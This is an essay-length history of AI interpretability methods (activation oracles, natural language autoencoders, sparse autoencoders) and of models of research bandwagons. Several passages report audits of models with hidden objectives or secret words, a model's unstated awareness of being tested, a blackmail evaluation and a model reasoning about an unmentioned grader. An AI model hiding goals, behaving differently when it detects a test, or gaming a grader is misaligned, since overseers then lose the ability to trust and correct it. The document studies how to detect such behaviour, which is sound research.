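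One commenter replied that full understanding is impossible because a capable model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If Gao would settle for explanations that are more reliable than today's, the commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic. The commenter still wanted the work to continue as one bet among several.

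Another commenter gave what may be the strongest reason to keep that bet. If developers use a partial method to detect bad reasoning and then select the models that pass, they may end up with models whose bad reasoning the method can't detect. A fuller understanding might let them correct the cause instead. The commenter thought "promising" should mean that a line of work could prove useful in ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. By that standard, two or three years of disappointing results would be weak evidence against a method.

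A 2026 blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, makes a different criticism of the pragmatic approach. It distinguishes learning how a model works from improving a chosen measure, such as how often a monitor catches deception. A pragmatic project that looks inside models uses resource-intensive tools, then has to compete with less demanding methods that don't need them. Projects survive if they improve the measure, whether or not anyone has learned anything. The post concludes that researchers should commit to one aim or the other.

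DeepMind's team had partly answered this in advance by allowing tests that measure understanding directly, such as predicting what a change to a model will do. The auditing game is one such test, because a team wins by finding the model's objective. Yet the success of semantic search there also supports the concern in the blog post, since a team could have won by searching the training data well and learned nothing about how the model works. That would be acceptable to somebody who only needs to know whether a model is safe to release. The choice between the two aims therefore depends partly on how long such shortcuts will keep working.

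### The perceptron comparison

People who fear that a field has given up too early often mention the perceptron, a simple neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s amid extravagant publicity. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such networks could not do. The usual example is "exclusive or", which should give "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single unit says "yes" when

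w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

where x₁ and x₂ are 1 or 0. With only one input on, it must say "yes", so w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both above zero, and so is their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. With neither on, it must say "no", so b is at most zero. Taking one b away from the sum can't lower it, so w₁ + w₂ + b is also above zero, and the unit wrongly says "yes" when both inputs are on.

A network with another layer can solve this easily, but nobody at the time had a good general way to train one. Minsky and Papert guessed that extending their work to networks with more layers would be fruitless. In the familiar story, their book stopped research on neural networks until 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, the training method developers still use.

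Historians doubt that the book did this alone. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued in 1996 that specialists already knew about many of the difficulties, and that interest and money had begun moving to other kinds of AI before 1969. He argued that people came to treat the book as a decisive refutation partly because that suited the rival approach. Some researchers continued their work throughout. Minsky and Papert maintained in 1988 that progress had nearly halted before they published, because the field lacked adequate theory.

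The tests of sparse autoencoders, like the proofs about single-layer perceptrons, cover particular versions of a method, so dismissing its successors requires a further guess. That guess is easier to check now, because anyone can download a trained dictionary and try to disprove it. Neural networks revived seventeen years after *Perceptrons*, so late 2026 is early to be certain about a method that DeepMind's team set aside in 2025. But the perceptron is famous because neural networks came back, and the methods that researchers dropped and never missed are seldom discussed. A single revival therefore doesn't show how often abandoning a method is a mistake.

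## Methods that describe activations in words, 2024 to 2026

Someone still has to work out what each latent in a sparse autoencoder means. Activation verbalisers are supposed to remove that step by describing the activation in words. Some of the people who built them had earlier tested sparse autoencoders. Adam Karvonen was first author on SAEBench, and Subhash Kantamneni helped lead the comparison on 113 datasets.

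Early methods from 2024, such as Patchscopes, put an activation into a language model that had not been trained to describe activations. The same year, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which trains a model to answer questions about activations. They took their training examples from conversations in which a model had been told, for example, to act like a pirate, so they knew the right answers.

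### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained LatentQA models on more varied data and tested them on harder tasks. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Researchers record activations while the original model processes a prompt, then give the oracle those activations and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

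The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each recorded activation. At an early layer, the researchers scale the recorded activation v to the length of the oracle's own activation h at that placeholder, and add it:

new h = h + |h| × v/|v|

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5, so a recorded activation of (0, 20) shrinks to (0, 5). Adding this to h gives (3, 9). The scaling lets researchers use activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without adjusting anything by hand.

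The training data consisted of about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about a model's instructions, taken from LatentQA;
- yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a review is positive;
- passages in which the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded activations, which made up about 60 per cent of the total.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on four auditing tasks. In one, called Taboo, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracles named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On three of the four tasks, the oracles matched or beat every other method, although they had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. On the other, prompting worked better.

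An oracle that is wrong about four times in five can provide leads at best. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that their oracles often guessed wrong and were not trained to express uncertainty. Anthropic, which took part in the work, added in its announcement that an oracle might make inferences the model had not made. For example, a model might represent several facts about a user without representing that the user is Irish, and the oracle might infer this from those facts.

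### Whose knowledge is it?

Three months earlier, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) had raised a similar problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, which tested Patchscopes and LatentQA. They called information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting. In one common test, a verbaliser receives activations from a text that mentions, say, a country, and has to name that country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B, the LatentQA model averaged 64 per cent, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama that saw the text and no activations. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence about what is inside the model.

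Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on biographies of invented people with invented tastes. Neither method could recover any of these facts from the model's activations. The researchers then reversed the experiment by teaching the facts to the verbaliser and not to the other model. A faithful verbaliser should again have scored zero, but the LatentQA version drew on its own training and gave the "right" answer 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the question.

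Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the invented-people test, using real foods and sports. Their oracles for open models got about 14 per cent of the answers right, compared with about 5 per cent for models without the training. This suggests that oracles can extract some privileged information, but not much.

Fellows in the MATS programme, supervised by Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, next tried the released oracles on several safety-related tasks. They rated about half of the answers in one test as vague. Their best experiment used problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact. They gave the oracle activations from phrases that appeared in the model's reasoning in both cases, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases and never correctly identified what was missing.

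One likely reason is text inversion, in which a verbaliser reconstructs the nearby text and answers from that. The fellows did find some signs that the oracle could pick up information beyond the text. When they steered a model slightly towards pirates, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the model's writing. They remained optimistic about this family of methods.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) blamed some of the faults on the training data, and proposed using better conversations and activations from several layers at once. The same researchers showed that results also depended on how the oracles were tested. One oracle answered "No" so often that its accuracy at detecting sycophancy was 50 per cent, although its AUROC was 0.83. On Taboo, accuracy rose from 47 to 94 per cent when they asked the same question ten times and kept only answers on which at least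 eight of the ten agreed, but this gave an answer in fewer than a fifth of cases.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle answers only the questions that somebody thinks to ask. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented Anthropic's method for getting descriptions without questions. It uses two models, which both start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The error trains both:

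loss = (squared distance between h and rebuilt h)

The reconstructor learns from this error directly. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning favours the ones that lead to smaller errors. For example, if the activation is (0.6, 0.8), a description that leads to the reconstruction (0.8, 0.6) has an error of 0.08, while one that leads to (0, 1) has an error of 0.40. Training favours the first description regardless of what it says.

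The loss does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. Without initial fine-tuning, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so the team first fine-tuned both models on Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. The rebuilt activations then explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the originals, and further training raised this to between 60 and 80 per cent.

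Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model had sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. This is good evidence that the method can suggest useful hypotheses, because the researchers confirmed this one independently in the training data.

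They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned it. For comparison, the descriptions indicated such awareness in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions. When the team made test prompts more realistic, the share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same. Nobody can directly check what the model believed, and in a test of whether it would blackmail someone, the descriptions showed less awareness than the model's own words did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare tests.

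Finally, they had an AI agent investigate a model with the hidden objective from Anthropic's earlier auditing game. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the objective without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders gave no reliable help. When agents could search the documents that had taught the model about flaws in reward models, searching worked well and the natural language autoencoder added nothing. The verbaliser had also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had learned from the same documents. Some of its descriptions may therefore have come from memory and not from the activations, a problem Li and colleagues warned about. This might not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the objective.

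### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that the descriptions made many false claims about the text. They advised people to read for themes and to trust a claim more if it recurred at several tokens. Training didn't reduce the number of false claims, even though deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones.

Zhang and Turner, whose study *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses, tested how much depends on Claude's initial guesses. They used Anthropic's released code to train two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For one of them, they told Claude to make its guesses false. They then counted how many of the finished autoencoder's statements were plausible, meaning true of the text:

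| Claude's initial guesses | Variance explained | Plausible statements before reinforcement learning | Plausible statements after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder rebuilt activations nearly as well as the first, even though 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. This may be partly because its descriptions still tended to quote the last word of the text correctly. When the researchers trained another autoencoder using only the part of Claude's guess that concerned the end of the text, it explained 67 per cent of the variance.

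The initial guesses don't determine everything. In another run, every initial guess ended with a call to destroy Carthage, and training removed that sentence within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B is also a much weaker model than Opus 4.6, whose autoencoder got 64 per cent of its claims about themes right but only 24 per cent of its claims about details.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined all four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 per cent of the statements in the autoencoders' descriptions. However, another language model that saw only the descriptions picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description offered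 "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". These names are all wrong, but they convey that the text was about somebody's real name.

Lek and colleagues trained their own versions and found that false claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found a roughly constant rate. Lek's group proposed a different reward, which limited the increase while keeping most of the useful information.

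Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the general objection that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still explain it wrongly. Similarly, a passport number identifies a person without describing them. Slava Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method, had found early evidence of this. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, his descriptions could be used to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

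### Tests closer to an audit

Auditors often have to examine a fine-tuned copy of a model, and training a new autoencoder for every copy would be expensive. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing autoencoders, unchanged, to 12 models that hid a secret word. The word appeared in the descriptions at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) recovered the word for most of its models by describing how the fine-tuned copy's activations differed from the original's.

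Bazzani and Mossing (2026) partly answer the question of privileged information in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge when a book was written or what a writer's native language was. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. The activations therefore seem to contain information that the model can't report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model may not need the descriptions.

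Bazzani and Mossing, who worked with Anthropic, also found that long training could make an autoencoder worse at some of these tasks while its reconstructions kept improving. They cite a later study led by Karvonen, in which several methods that use activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

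### Is the pattern repeating?

The new methods came with memorable demonstrations, as sparse autoencoders had with Golden Gate Claude. In one, an oracle identified the secret word "tree". In another, Anthropic's researchers edited a description to replace a rabbit with a mouse, turned the edit into a steering vector, and changed the rhyme in Opus 4.6's couplet. The steering worked only about half the time. As with sparse autoencoders, researchers also have a reconstruction score that is a poor measure of usefulness.

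These methods have been tested better than earlier ones. Karvonen's and Anthropic's teams both compared their methods with others on downstream tasks in their first papers, while most such comparisons for sparse autoencoders did not appear until 2025. Burns and the early sparse autoencoder researchers had also been open about limits, but Anthropic went further and measured how often its descriptions were false. It released training code and trained autoencoders, and outsiders published critical tests within about four months. Anthropic did not release the versions for Claude, so outsiders could not test them, and the worst results therefore come from smaller models.

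Activation verbalisers have gained attention but have not yet had a clear public correction. Most of the critics are testing or repairing the methods, and none of the main groups has announced that it is moving away from them. Anthropic has since used natural language autoencoders on Claude Mythos Preview and during the training of Opus 4.8, where the descriptions suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned. The descriptions gave researchers something to investigate in these cases, but none of these tests supports the much larger claim that a model is safe because its descriptions contain nothing alarming.

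## Do models of scientific bandwagons fit these cases?

Researchers crowded into fashionable methods long before anyone worked on AI alignment. At least four well-known accounts describe how this happens: a warning by the founder of information theory, a sociologist's study of cancer research, an economic model of imitation, and the curve that the consultancy Gartner draws for its clients. Nobody seems to have formally applied any of them to alignment research. The closest equivalents are informal comments, such as agarriga's post calling sparse autoencoders a bubble that had popped.

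Testing the accounts requires the dates for all six methods in one place:

| Method | First wide attention | First serious critique | Decisive test or announcement | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 2017 among researchers, end of 2022 among the public | August 2022, OpenAI's own warning that it would not be enough | No single test; in 2023 OpenAI said it would not scale to superintelligence | A standard part of training, though a smaller one than before |
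| Debate | 2018, in a fairly small group | 2020, obfuscated arguments | None yet | Research |
| Contrast-consistent search | December 2022 | March 2023, Roger's experiments | December 2023, the proof and tests by Farquhar and colleagues | Mostly a baseline, though the idea of using consistency survives |
| Steering vectors | 2023 | 2024, Tan, Chanin and colleagues | 2025, AxBench | Research and auditing |
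| Sparse autoencoders | Late 2023 | May 2024, Casper's post | March 2025, Google DeepMind's announcement | Searching for unexpected concepts |
| Activation verbalisers | 2025 to 2026 | 2025, Li and colleagues | None yet | Auditing, mainly at Anthropic |

Several entries are judgement calls. For example, if a critique must include experiments, the first critique of sparse autoencoders would be a later comparison with simpler methods instead of Casper's post.

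For three of the methods, the critique came before most of the attention and evidently didn't prevent it. OpenAI published its warning about RLHF three months before it released ChatGPT, Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments before most groups started working on debate, and Li and colleagues tested early verbalisers three months before activation oracles appeared.

The time from wide attention to a decisive result was about a year for contrast-consistent search, a year and a half for sparse autoencoders and up to two years for steering vectors. Contrast-consistent search was easy to check, which helps explain its quick correction. But steering vectors were just as easy to check, and nobody compared them with good prompts on a large scale until 2025. A method that is easy to check can be corrected quickly, but only if someone decides to run the comparison.

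### Shannon's warning

Claude Shannon founded information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages, in 1948. By 1956, people were applying it to biology, psychology, linguistics, economics and other fields. In a one-page editorial, *The Bandwagon*, Shannon (1956) told his colleagues that the theory had perhaps "been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". He attributed this to publicity, its novelty and its links with fashionable fields such as computing and automation.

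Shannon objected mainly to people who borrowed information theory's vocabulary without doing the work to justify it. For example, someone might claim that people sometimes behave like an ideal decoder, a device that recovers a message from a noisy signal as accurately as possible. That claim has to be tested by experiments under many different conditions, because no theorem can settle it. He asked researchers in other fields to learn the mathematics first, and asked his own field to publish fewer and better papers and to criticise them harder before submitting them.

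RLHF fits this warning best, because people carried the word "aligned" over from models that followed instructions to the much harder problem of controlling superhuman systems. In 2023 Christiano objected to the vague association between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. He was questioning an enthusiasm he had helped to start, much as Shannon had.

Researchers have also called a direction in a model's activations "honesty", a latent "deception" and a probe's output "knowledge". Each label needs its own experiments to support it. Farquhar and colleagues ran such experiments for "knowledge" and found that the probes often tracked something else.

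The comparison works less well for sparse autoencoders. The core of information theory was proven mathematics, and Shannon doubted only some of its uses in other fields. People doubted the core claim of sparse autoencoders, that the dictionary contains the concepts the model uses. They also doubted the core claim of contrast-consistent search, whose loss turned out not to favour truth over other properties.

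Shannon also feared that his field's "somewhat artificial prosperity" could collapse overnight. It didn't, and engineers still use his theory to design communication systems. Information theory may have had a hype cycle, since interest soared and Shannon publicly corrected claims about it, although he didn't name anyone who had made them. If so, a method can go through a hype cycle and still be sound.

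### Problems that people can finish

Shannon described a bandwagon from the inside but said little about why individual researchers joined. Fujimura, in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), tried to find out by interviewing scientists, students, administrators and company managers, and by observing laboratories. She defined a bandwagon as large numbers of people, laboratories and organisations committing their resources to one approach to a problem.

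The approach in this case combined the oncogene theory, which held that certain normal genes can turn into genes that cause cancer, with recombinant DNA technology, a set of techniques for cutting, copying and reading DNA. By the early 1980s, these techniques had become routine. Laboratories could buy a manual of recipes, order materials by post and use machines for some steps. A student who had never sequenced DNA worked out about 1,000 units in seven months. One oncogene laboratory received so many requests for its DNA probes that a technician spent all day making and posting them, until the laboratory handed its stocks to a non-profit supplier.

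Fujimura argued that the combination spread because it gave people "doable" problems. Researchers could tackle them with the standard tools, using equipment their laboratories had or could easily get, and the results would satisfy funders, journals and others who mattered. One researcher told her the steps were to identify a protein, clone its gene and then sequence the gene. He added that there was always money for sequencing, and that it would produce some information even though it might not solve cancer.

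The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) counted 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983, and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. The NIH only created the category in 1983, so the first count may have missed some projects. But its spending on genetic manipulation in cancer research, which it tracked for longer, also rose from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987. Fujimura argues that by 1984, people were joining the bandwagon mainly because so many others had.

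This account fits sparse autoencoders best of the four. Superposition was the theory, and the autoencoder was the standard tool for exploring it. A newcomer could train a small dictionary or propose a new design, then report how well it reconstructed activations. Google DeepMind later gave away its trained dictionaries, as the oncogene laboratory had done with its probes. Fellows who needed publications had much the same reasons to choose such a problem as Fujimura's young biologists, who had to produce data quickly to win a grant.

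Both bandwagons also had something outsiders could grasp. The director of the National Cancer Institute told Fujimura that members of Congress would fall asleep if he tried to explain molecular genetics, but paid attention when he said that they themselves carried genes that could cause cancer. Golden Gate Claude played a similar role for sparse autoencoders.

The rush into sparse autoencoders differs from Fujimura's case in two ways. Fujimura had to explain why established scientists would give up years of work, while many of the people who took up sparse autoencoders were new to research and had little to give up, so a weaker attraction might have been enough for them. The order of events was also different. Recombinant DNA techniques became standard before the rush into oncogenes, but Gemma Scope came out in 2024, after many newcomers had already started. They had to make do with small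 models and the recipes in the first papers.

Steering vectors fit the bandwagon models almost as well, because anyone could make a vector within minutes. So does contrast-consistent search, on a smaller scale. Activation verbalisers have started the same way, with free code and trained models for outsiders to use.

RLHF fits the bandwagon models only in part. The 2017 experiments made training on human judgements look doable to researchers who, by Christiano's account, had thought it impractical. But applying it to GPT-3 took paid raters and a very large model, which few groups could afford. Its later spread probably owed more to companies that wanted a better product.

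Critics of these methods, including Roger, often used the same free tools that had attracted people to the methods. Fujimura's interviews ended in 1986, while the oncogene bandwagon was still growing, so she had no reason to discuss how standard tools might also help end a bandwagon. She left it as an empirical question whether combinations of theory and tools explain other bandwagons.

### Following other people's choices

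People may also join a crowd because they take its size as evidence. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) mentions academics who choose a "hot" topic as one example. That paper and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently showed how sensible people who learn from one another can all make the same mistake.

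Suppose researchers choose one after another between methods A and B, one of which is better. Each researcher has private evidence, such as a small experiment, that points to the better method 70 per cent of the time. They can see earlier researchers' choices but not their evidence. If the evidence for A and B seems equally strong overall, they choose the method their own evidence favours.

The first researcher follows her own evidence. So does the second, because even if his evidence conflicts with her choice, the two cancel out and he goes with his own. If both chose A and the third researcher's evidence favours B, it cancels out one of the earlier choices and leaves the other, so she should still give A a 70 per cent chance of being better. She should therefore choose A whatever her own experiment showed. The fourth researcher learns nothing new from her choice, so he is in the same position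 as she was, and so is everyone after him. Economists call this an informational cascade.

The first two researchers are both right 49 per cent of the time and both wrong 9 per cent of the time. In the remaining 42 per cent they disagree, and the third researcher starts afresh. The share of cascades that settle on the worse method is therefore:

0.3² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 16 per cent

A cascade will have started by the tenth researcher nearly 99 per cent of the time. A hundred people may then be using method A based on two people's evidence. If all hundred had pooled their evidence and chosen the method that most of it favoured, they would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

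The result depends on how people break ties. Here they follow their own evidence, which is Banerjee's rule. Bikhchandani and colleagues had people toss a coin instead, which raises the share of wrong cascades to about 25 per cent because the second choice may match the first by luck.

Cascades are also fragile because so little evidence supports them. If one published result favours B and is as reliable as a researcher's private evidence, the next researcher has reason to use her own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of published results on a line of 1,000 people whose private evidence is right 75 per cent of the time. With nothing published, they end up in the correct cascade 81 per cent of the time. This rises to 86 per cent with an average of one published result and to 98 per cent with an average of ten.

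The same paper lists conditions for recognising a cascade outside the model, and the alignment cases meet some of them better than others. Alignment researchers do choose one after another and watch what others choose. But people in a cascade see only each other's choices, whereas alignment researchers also explain their reasons in papers and long online arguments. Redwood Research is an exception because most of its evidence about interpretability stayed unpublished, so other researchers could not draw on it, much like the third researcher's evidence.

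A clear case of a cascade also requires that people have no other reason to imitate. The fellows who took up sparse autoencoders had several, including mentors, shared tools and possible employers. Banerjee distinguishes his model from cases where an activity becomes more worthwhile because others are doing related things, and from a model by Scharfstein and Stein in which people imitate to convince somebody else that they are right. Both may describe a new researcher's situation better than a pure cascade does.

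The hardest condition to check is whether people ignored their own evidence, because nobody seems to have recorded what newcomers privately thought of sparse autoencoders before they started working on them. Many may have had no evidence to ignore, in which case following an experienced mentor was reasonable. Bikhchandani and colleagues also show that if the first person to choose is even slightly better informed than the rest, everyone else follows at once. Anthropic's early commitment might have worked like this. If it did, the number of researchers who followed reflected little more than one company's judgement.

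The cascade model better explains some reactions to DeepMind's March 2025 announcement. The people who told Garriga-Alonso that sparse autoencoders don't work may have been copying DeepMind's decision without weighing the evidence. But many others kept working on the method, which isn't what happens when a cascade reverses.

Contrast-consistent search fits bandwagon models poorly because people's reasons for gaining and losing interest were public. They became interested because they had read the paper, and they lost interest after others published experiments and a proof.

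Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a case of corn planting that resembles the history of sparse autoencoders in one respect. None of the 84 growers in a New Mexico village planted a hybrid corn in 1945. Two years later 60 per cent did, because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1949 only 3 per cent did, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. Sparse autoencoders similarly did well on reconstruction, which people measured first, and badly on several uses that they tested later. Bikhchandani and colleagues present the corn as a possible cascade that corrected itself, but the growers may just have tried it and disliked it. Researchers who gave up sparse autoencoders after testing them were also learning from direct experience.

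Imitation isn't always harmful either. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2024 review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, reports that watching others can pool information efficiently, but can also spread mistakes or stop learning altogether.

### Gartner's curve

Gartner sells its curve as a way for companies to decide when to invest in a new technology. It has five phases:

- in the innovation trigger, a possible breakthrough attracts publicity, often before anyone has a usable product;
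- at the peak of inflated expectations, people hear about some successes and often many failures;
- in the trough of disillusionment, experiments fail and interest falls;
- on the slope of enlightenment, people learn where the technology helps, and improved versions appear;
- on the plateau of productivity, mainstream use takes off.

Sparse autoencoders seem to follow the first four phases closely. The 2023 papers were the trigger, the peak came around Golden Gate Claude in May 2024, and the trough followed in early 2025. OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment and the searches of large text collections could belong to the slope. Steering vectors followed a similar path, with high hopes in 2023, disappointing results on AxBench, and later a role in auditing.

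RLHF doesn't fit the curve. Criticism of it grew after 2022, but companies kept using it, so it reached the plateau without a trough. Debate went through the phases in the wrong order, since its main disappointment came in 2020, before most of the experiments. Contrast-consistent search reached the trough within a year and has not come out of it. The 2025 work on internal coherence also relies on consistency, but it is a different method. If it counted as the slope of enlightenment for contrast-consistent search, hardly any failure would count against the curve.

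Critics have long complained that many technologies don't follow the curve. Only a useful technology can reach the plateau, so anyone who draws the whole curve in advance assumes the technology will turn out to be useful. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for evidence nearly two decades after Gartner introduced the model, because of claims that it could forecast how technologies develop.

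The curve also has no fixed timescale, which makes it easy to fit to past events but hard to use for prediction. Even if activation verbalisers are near the peak in late 2026, a trough and recovery may not follow. A popular method can avoid the trough, as RLHF did, or enter it and not recover, as happened with contrast-consistent search. Even where the curve fits, it only describes how interest rose and fell, whereas Fujimura and the economists tried to explain why researchers crowded in.

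Calling sparse autoencoders a bubble has a similar problem. In a financial bubble, each buyer pays more than the last, which is why Bikhchandani and colleagues wrote that their basic model does not directly apply to bubbles. Sparse autoencoders became easier to work on as they became popular, because people shared their dictionaries, so "bandwagon" fits them better in that respect.

### Debate and the limits of six cases

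None of the four accounts fits the history of debate, mainly because they describe crowds and debate never attracted one. Shannon's complaint doesn't apply, since the people who proposed debate stated its limits and revised their own expectations. There was no cascade either, because the same few researchers kept working on it and published their reasons.

Fujimura's account may still help explain why debate didn't attract a crowd. For years, debate had a theory but no easy-to-use standard tools, so few newcomers could finish a project on it in a few weeks. This fits her argument, but it is only one case, and other explanations are possible, such as that the obfuscated-arguments problem discouraged people.

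Six methods are too few to show that one account is better than another in general, and the sample is biased. Most of them are included because they became popular and then disappointed people, so they can't show how often popular methods disappoint. A fair sample would include methods that became popular and worked, methods that failed before anyone noticed them, and older methods that held up well, such as linear probes.

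The six cases are also not independent. Christiano worked on both RLHF and debate, and named the problem that contrast-consistent search tried to solve. Nanda trained many of the people who took up sparse autoencoders, helped test the method, and later supervised tests of activation oracles. Anthropic was involved in several of the cases. If the same few people and companies shaped most of these methods, a pattern that recurs across the cases may reflect the habits of those people and companies rather than anything general about science.

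Telling a cascade from a group of people who each found a method convincing would require records of what researchers thought before they saw what others had chosen. A fellowship could easily collect these by asking applicants which methods they consider most promising, and why, before it announces its mentors.

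## Wasted effort or efficient exploration?

A method can attract many researchers and then disappoint without anyone having wasted their time, because somebody had to find out whether it worked. Researchers wasted effort only if they could have learned the same things sooner, or with fewer people, given what they knew at the time rather than in hindsight. If ten teams each try a different method with a one-in-ten chance of working, about nine will fail, even if none of them chose badly.

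### How to divide researchers between two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how a scientific community should divide its researchers among rival ideas. He imagined eighteenth-century chemists choosing between the phlogiston theory of burning and Lavoisier's chemistry. In the morning the evidence favours phlogiston by 51 to 49, and at noon an experiment reverses the figures. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all work on phlogiston in the morning and on Lavoisier's theory in the afternoon. Each chemist's choice is reasonable, but the community would do better to keep some chemists working on each theory.

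For a worked example, suppose 100 researchers can use method A or method B to solve a problem. A has a 60 per cent chance of being the right method and B has 30 per cent, which leaves 10 per cent for neither. If a method is right, n people working on it will succeed with probability 1 − e^(−n/20). That is 39 per cent for 10 people and 95 per cent for 60, so each extra person adds less than the one before. With n people on A and the rest on B, the chance that somebody solves the problem is:

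0.6 × (1 − e^(−n/20)) + 0.3 × (1 − e^(−(100 − n)/20))

| People on A | People on B | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 60% |
| 90 | 10 | 71% |
| 80 | 20 | 78% |
| 57 | 43 | 83% |
| 50 | 50 | 83% |

At the best split, moving one more person either way makes no difference. Kitcher derived a formula for that point:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

N is the number of people, p₁ and p₂ are the two methods' chances, and k, here 1/20, measures how quickly the methods respond to effort. The formula gives (5 + 0.69) / 0.1, or about 57.

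The first 10 people to move to B add almost 12 percentage points, about as much as the next 33 combined. A method's popularity therefore does little harm if a fair number of people still work on the alternatives, but a lot if hardly anyone does. Very small communities are an exception, since in this example a group of 14 people or fewer should all work on A.

Kitcher also asked what would happen if researchers cared only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method had an equal chance of winning it. They would leave a crowded method whenever a less crowded one gave them better odds. In this example they would split 72 to 28 between the two methods and succeed 81 per cent of the time, much more often than high-minded researchers who all choose the likelier method.

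Real science has something like this prize, because most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) explained this custom as a way to spread effort over research programmes. He argued that it works especially well where a second success adds little to the first. Alignment research fits that condition poorly, because a second team that checks whether a safety method works adds a great deal. That team usually gets less credit than the one that proposed the method.

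Prize-seekers can also get stuck on a crowded method if the alternative needs a critical mass. Suppose progress is slow at first and a method reaches its full chance of success only with 30 people. By Kitcher's formula, someone who leaves a crowd of 100 on A to work alone on B cuts their chance of the prize from 0.6 to 0.1 per cent. If ten people move together, each has a chance of nearly 0.8 per cent. Kitcher concluded that laboratory directors can help by taking their whole group with them when they switch. Google DeepMind's interpretability team switched together in 2025, and fellowship mentors can do the same with each new cohort.

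We can't work out from this how many people should have worked on sparse autoencoders. Purely to keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumed that at most one of the two methods could succeed, but prompts, probes and sparse autoencoders can each be useful for different jobs. He also assumed that researchers know each method's chance of success, which he admitted was an idealisation. In 2023 nobody could have reliably estimated that chance for sparse autoencoders.

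### Why some disagreement helps for a while

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied a related danger, that a community may drop a good idea too early because everyone hears the same bad news. His example was stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, but it had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Bacterial explanations of ulcers stayed out of favour until the 1980s, when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived them with work that later won a Nobel Prize. (Historians have questioned how much that one study mattered.)

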